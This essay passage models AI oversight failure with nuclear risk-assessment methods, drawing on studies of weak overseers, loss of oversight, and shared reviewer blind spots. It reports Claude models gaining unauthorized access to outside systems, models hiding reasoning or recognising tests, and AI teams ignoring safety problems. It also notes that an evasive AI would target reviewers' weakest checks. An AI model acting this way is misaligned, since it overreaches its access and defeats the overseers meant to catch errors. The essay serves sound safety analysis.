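Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, with one side trying to defeat oversight and the other acting as overseer. They then gave each model separate scores for the two roles using the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

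p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's score minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the gap is zero and 1 game in 11 when it is 400 points. This is also a load and capacity model, since only the difference between the two scores matters.

General ability improves a model's performance more in some games than in others, so the researchers estimated this effect for each game. The table shows the estimated success of oversight when the stronger system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

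| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The figures also assume the best possible use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time works only about half the time.

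In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from greater general ability than the opponents trying to defeat them did. This is encouraging for oversight by AIs that can improve along with the systems they check. But people's ability will not rise with each new model, so a person working without better tools will fall further behind those systems.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models were told to be deceptive, the malicious code was often obvious to humans, and the escapes were only role-played. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of any reviewer's miss probability, but they support the general claim that oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens.

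Engels and colleagues also suggest a calculation over time. If a company needs a new round of oversight at regular intervals, and one failure would mean losing control permanently, the probability of still being in control falls exponentially. Suppose that each monthly round has a 1% chance of failing. The company would then have an even chance of keeping control for

ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69 months

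or almost six years. This assumes a constant failure probability, just as a standard PRA does. If the monthly figure instead doubled every year as models improved, that period would shrink to less than three years.

### The evidence that reviewers rely on

Capacity also depends on what reviewers can see. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the research literature.

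Most of these concern the technical basis of oversight rather than reviewers' fatigue or loss of skill. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in text, which people and other AI systems can check. This evidence could weaken if future models reasoned mainly in an internal form that nobody can read. Tests of a model's behavior are also less informative if the model recognizes them as tests.

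The report rates each pathway for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches its rated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence with no clear fallback. These ratings are expert judgments, like the TIRGALEX panel's aging factors, and an analyst should use them with similar caution. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

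According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, existing techniques largely work for today's systems. But developers do not routinely track many of the properties those techniques depend on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, which a nuclear analyst would call a hidden failure.

At least one of these pressures is already visible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI says it did not intend this change, but its chief scientist expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

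The number of pathways matters as well as their individual ratings. Suppose that three independent pathways each had a 30% chance of disabling the same source of evidence. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

The pathways are unlikely to be independent, though, because larger-scale training could drive several of them. If so, the chance of losing at least one source of evidence is lower than 66%, but the chance of losing several together is higher.

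### Two reviewers who share failures

Suppose that two reviewers check every action and each misses 10% of dangerous errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause that defeats both, such as a misleading summary on the screen. The shared cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each reviewer independently misses another 0.09. Both now miss the same error about

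0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 1.8%

of the time. A small overlap has almost doubled the number of errors that get through. Nuclear analysts call the shared fraction beta (β).

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

If a tenth of misses are shared, adding reviewers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 1%. Sharing matters even more for good reviewers. If each reviewer missed only 1% of errors and a tenth of those misses were shared, a joint miss would be about 11 times as likely as it would be if the reviewers missed errors independently.

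The two aging valves described earlier deteriorated together but failed independently, whereas here one event defeats both barriers. For example, a budget cut at a drifting organization could overload every reviewer. The bowtie model of losing control of AI leaves out such shared causes when it multiplies its barriers' failure probabilities.

The difficulty of an error is a shared cause too, because both reviewers face the same error. In the load and capacity example, suppose we add a second reviewer with the same average ability, and the two reviewers' moment-to-moment lapses are independent. Each misses 5% of errors at first, so full independence would predict that both miss 0.25%. The true figure is about 1.7%, because both tend to miss a very hard error. After two years of rising difficulty, each misses 26% and both miss about 15%, although neither reviewer's ability has declined. Adding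 the second reviewer therefore cuts missed errors by about two-thirds at first, but by less than half two years later.

### Whether AI reviewers help

Companies increasingly have AI check AI. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and a company can test it on thousands of seeded errors in an afternoon. But two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors. If each copy missed 10% of errors and 90% of those misses were shared, adding the second copy would reduce missed errors only from 10% to about 9%. An AI reviewer may also share weaknesses with the agent it checks, in which case it is least likely to find the errors the agent makes.

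A person and an AI system might share fewer weaknesses. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the testers approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check would have allowed. If human and automated failures had been independent, the testers would have approved about 100. The difference is small, but mostly because the testers approved so many commands that it could not have been much larger.

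Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which a configuration mistake connected some Claude models to the internet, and the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 records for such incidents, and reported three in July. The search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Staff found that set separately in August, while gathering material for METR.

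Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test, because a system that missed half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

Groups of AI agents can also behave worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Having the agents criticize each other's work did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead restored single-agent behavior, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. The gap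 between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable, so better models may not remove it.

If AI reviewers copied each other's decisions, a calculation that treats them as independent could greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose each of two reviewers working alone approves a bad action 2% of the time, but the second agrees 40% of the time after seeing the first approve it. Both would then approve it 0.8% of the time, 20 times the 0.04% expected if they decided independently. Hiding each reviewer's decision from the other would remove this influence, but not the blind spots they share.

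The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* worked on software and consulting proposals, so teams of AI reviewers might behave differently. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that the best remedy varied between settings. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget, while agents placing group orders did better when they had to read their messages first. A company would have to test its own arrangement of AI reviewers rather than assume a published remedy will work there.

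### What the nuclear reply would require

Supporters of the nuclear method can reply that PRA has long included common-cause failures, and that the Surry study shows analysts can include loads and capacities too. An analyst could replace the reviewer's aging factor with two curves, one for difficulty and one for ability, and add a beta for every pair of barriers.

The reply is right about the mathematics, but nuclear analysts had not settled how the two problems combine. The NRC study assumed that aging could raise a component's total failure rate, but described aging's effect on the shared fraction of failures as unknown. It also excluded changes in human error over time.

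The calculation would need at least three kinds of data about AI oversight, including data that separate the difficulty of the task from the ability of the reviewers. To get these, an organization could give its reviewers two sets of seeded errors at every test, one from an old model and one from the newest. If reviewers miss more of the new errors but no more of the old ones, the task has become harder. If they also miss more of the old ones, their ability has fallen. The organization would need enough old errors that reviewers couldn't remember the answers. In the worked example, detecting two years of rising difficulty would take about 45 seeded errors in each period, while detecting two years of falling ability would take about 1,500. An organization could therefore learn that the task was getting harder long before it could tell whether its reviewers' ability was also falling.

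Estimating beta requires showing both reviewers the same seeded errors without letting either see the other's decisions. If each reviewer misses 10% of the errors and half of those misses are shared, a test with roughly 100 errors would usually be enough to detect this. If only a tenth of the misses are shared, distinguishing that from full independence would take about 1,400 errors. The same test could compare a human with an AI reviewer, or two AI reviewers built on different models. Taylor recommends research on which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. *Loss of Oversight* also advises developers to keep some sources of evidence out of training, so that those sources remain an independent check on the others.

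The third requirement is a forecast of difficulty, which is much easier to make for a pipe. The plant's design largely determines the pressure in its pipes, and engineers can measure it. A developer can test reviewers on a new model's errors before release, but cannot do so for a model it has yet to train. An AI system that tried to avoid detection would be harder still to model because it might choose the actions that its reviewers were worst at checking, whereas the water pressure in a pipe does not depend on where the wall is thinnest. For such a system, the average miss probability on seeded errors would be too optimistic, so the analyst would need the miss probability for the errors that reviewers find hardest.
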